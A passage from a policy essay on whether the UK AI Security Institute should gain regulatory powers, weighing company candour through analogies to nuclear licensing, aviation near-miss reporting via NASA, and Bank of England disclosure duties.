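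A regulator devoted only to safety can also be too cautious, since it gets the blame for accidents but little credit for useful products. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no construction of new power reactors between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak demand for electricity explain much of that gap, but many supporters of nuclear power also blame slow and expensive licensing.

### Would legal powers make companies less candid?

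A company that finds something alarming in its own model can tell AISI without risking a fine. It might be slower to tell a regulator, and its lawyers would probably want to approve every message. Giving AISI regulatory powers could therefore get it more documents but fewer frank conversations. Some of what developers now provide, such as early versions of safeguards, would also be hard to specify in a law.

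Aviation again offers some evidence. In December 1974 an airliner hit a hill near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same hill weeks earlier, but had told only their own company. The FAA then set up a scheme for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports and removed the names.

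Banking, by contrast, suggests that a regulator's power to punish can encourage companies to disclose problems. British banks must tell the Bank of England anything about themselves that it would reasonably expect to know, and it can fine those that do not. Banks have good reason to report a problem early, since hiding it could make the punishment worse. AI developers might do the same if they had a similar duty.

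A bank cannot easily serve British customers while avoiding British regulators, but an American AI company can keep a new model in the United States. The leading American developers could hardly move their staff and data centres abroad to escape a duty to show their models to CAISI. The risk that companies will be less candid is therefore greater for AISI than it would be for CAISI, and Reynolds's objection is much weaker in the American case.

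Creating a separate regulator would protect companies' candour with AISI only if the law limited what AISI had to tell the regulator. Companies would treat AISI as the regulator's agent if it had to report everything, but if it were barred from reporting anything, the regulator might never learn of a danger AISI had found.

A compromise could follow NASA's scheme, which keeps pilots' ordinary mistakes confidential, but not accidents or crimes. AISI could keep most flaws confidential while the developer fixed them, but report a model to the regulator if the model gave serious help with a biological weapon or the developer refused to fix a grave weakness. Companies would need to know in advance which findings AISI would pass on, so Parliament or ministers would have to define the harms they consider unacceptable. The lack of such a definition is the first of the committee's ten gaps.
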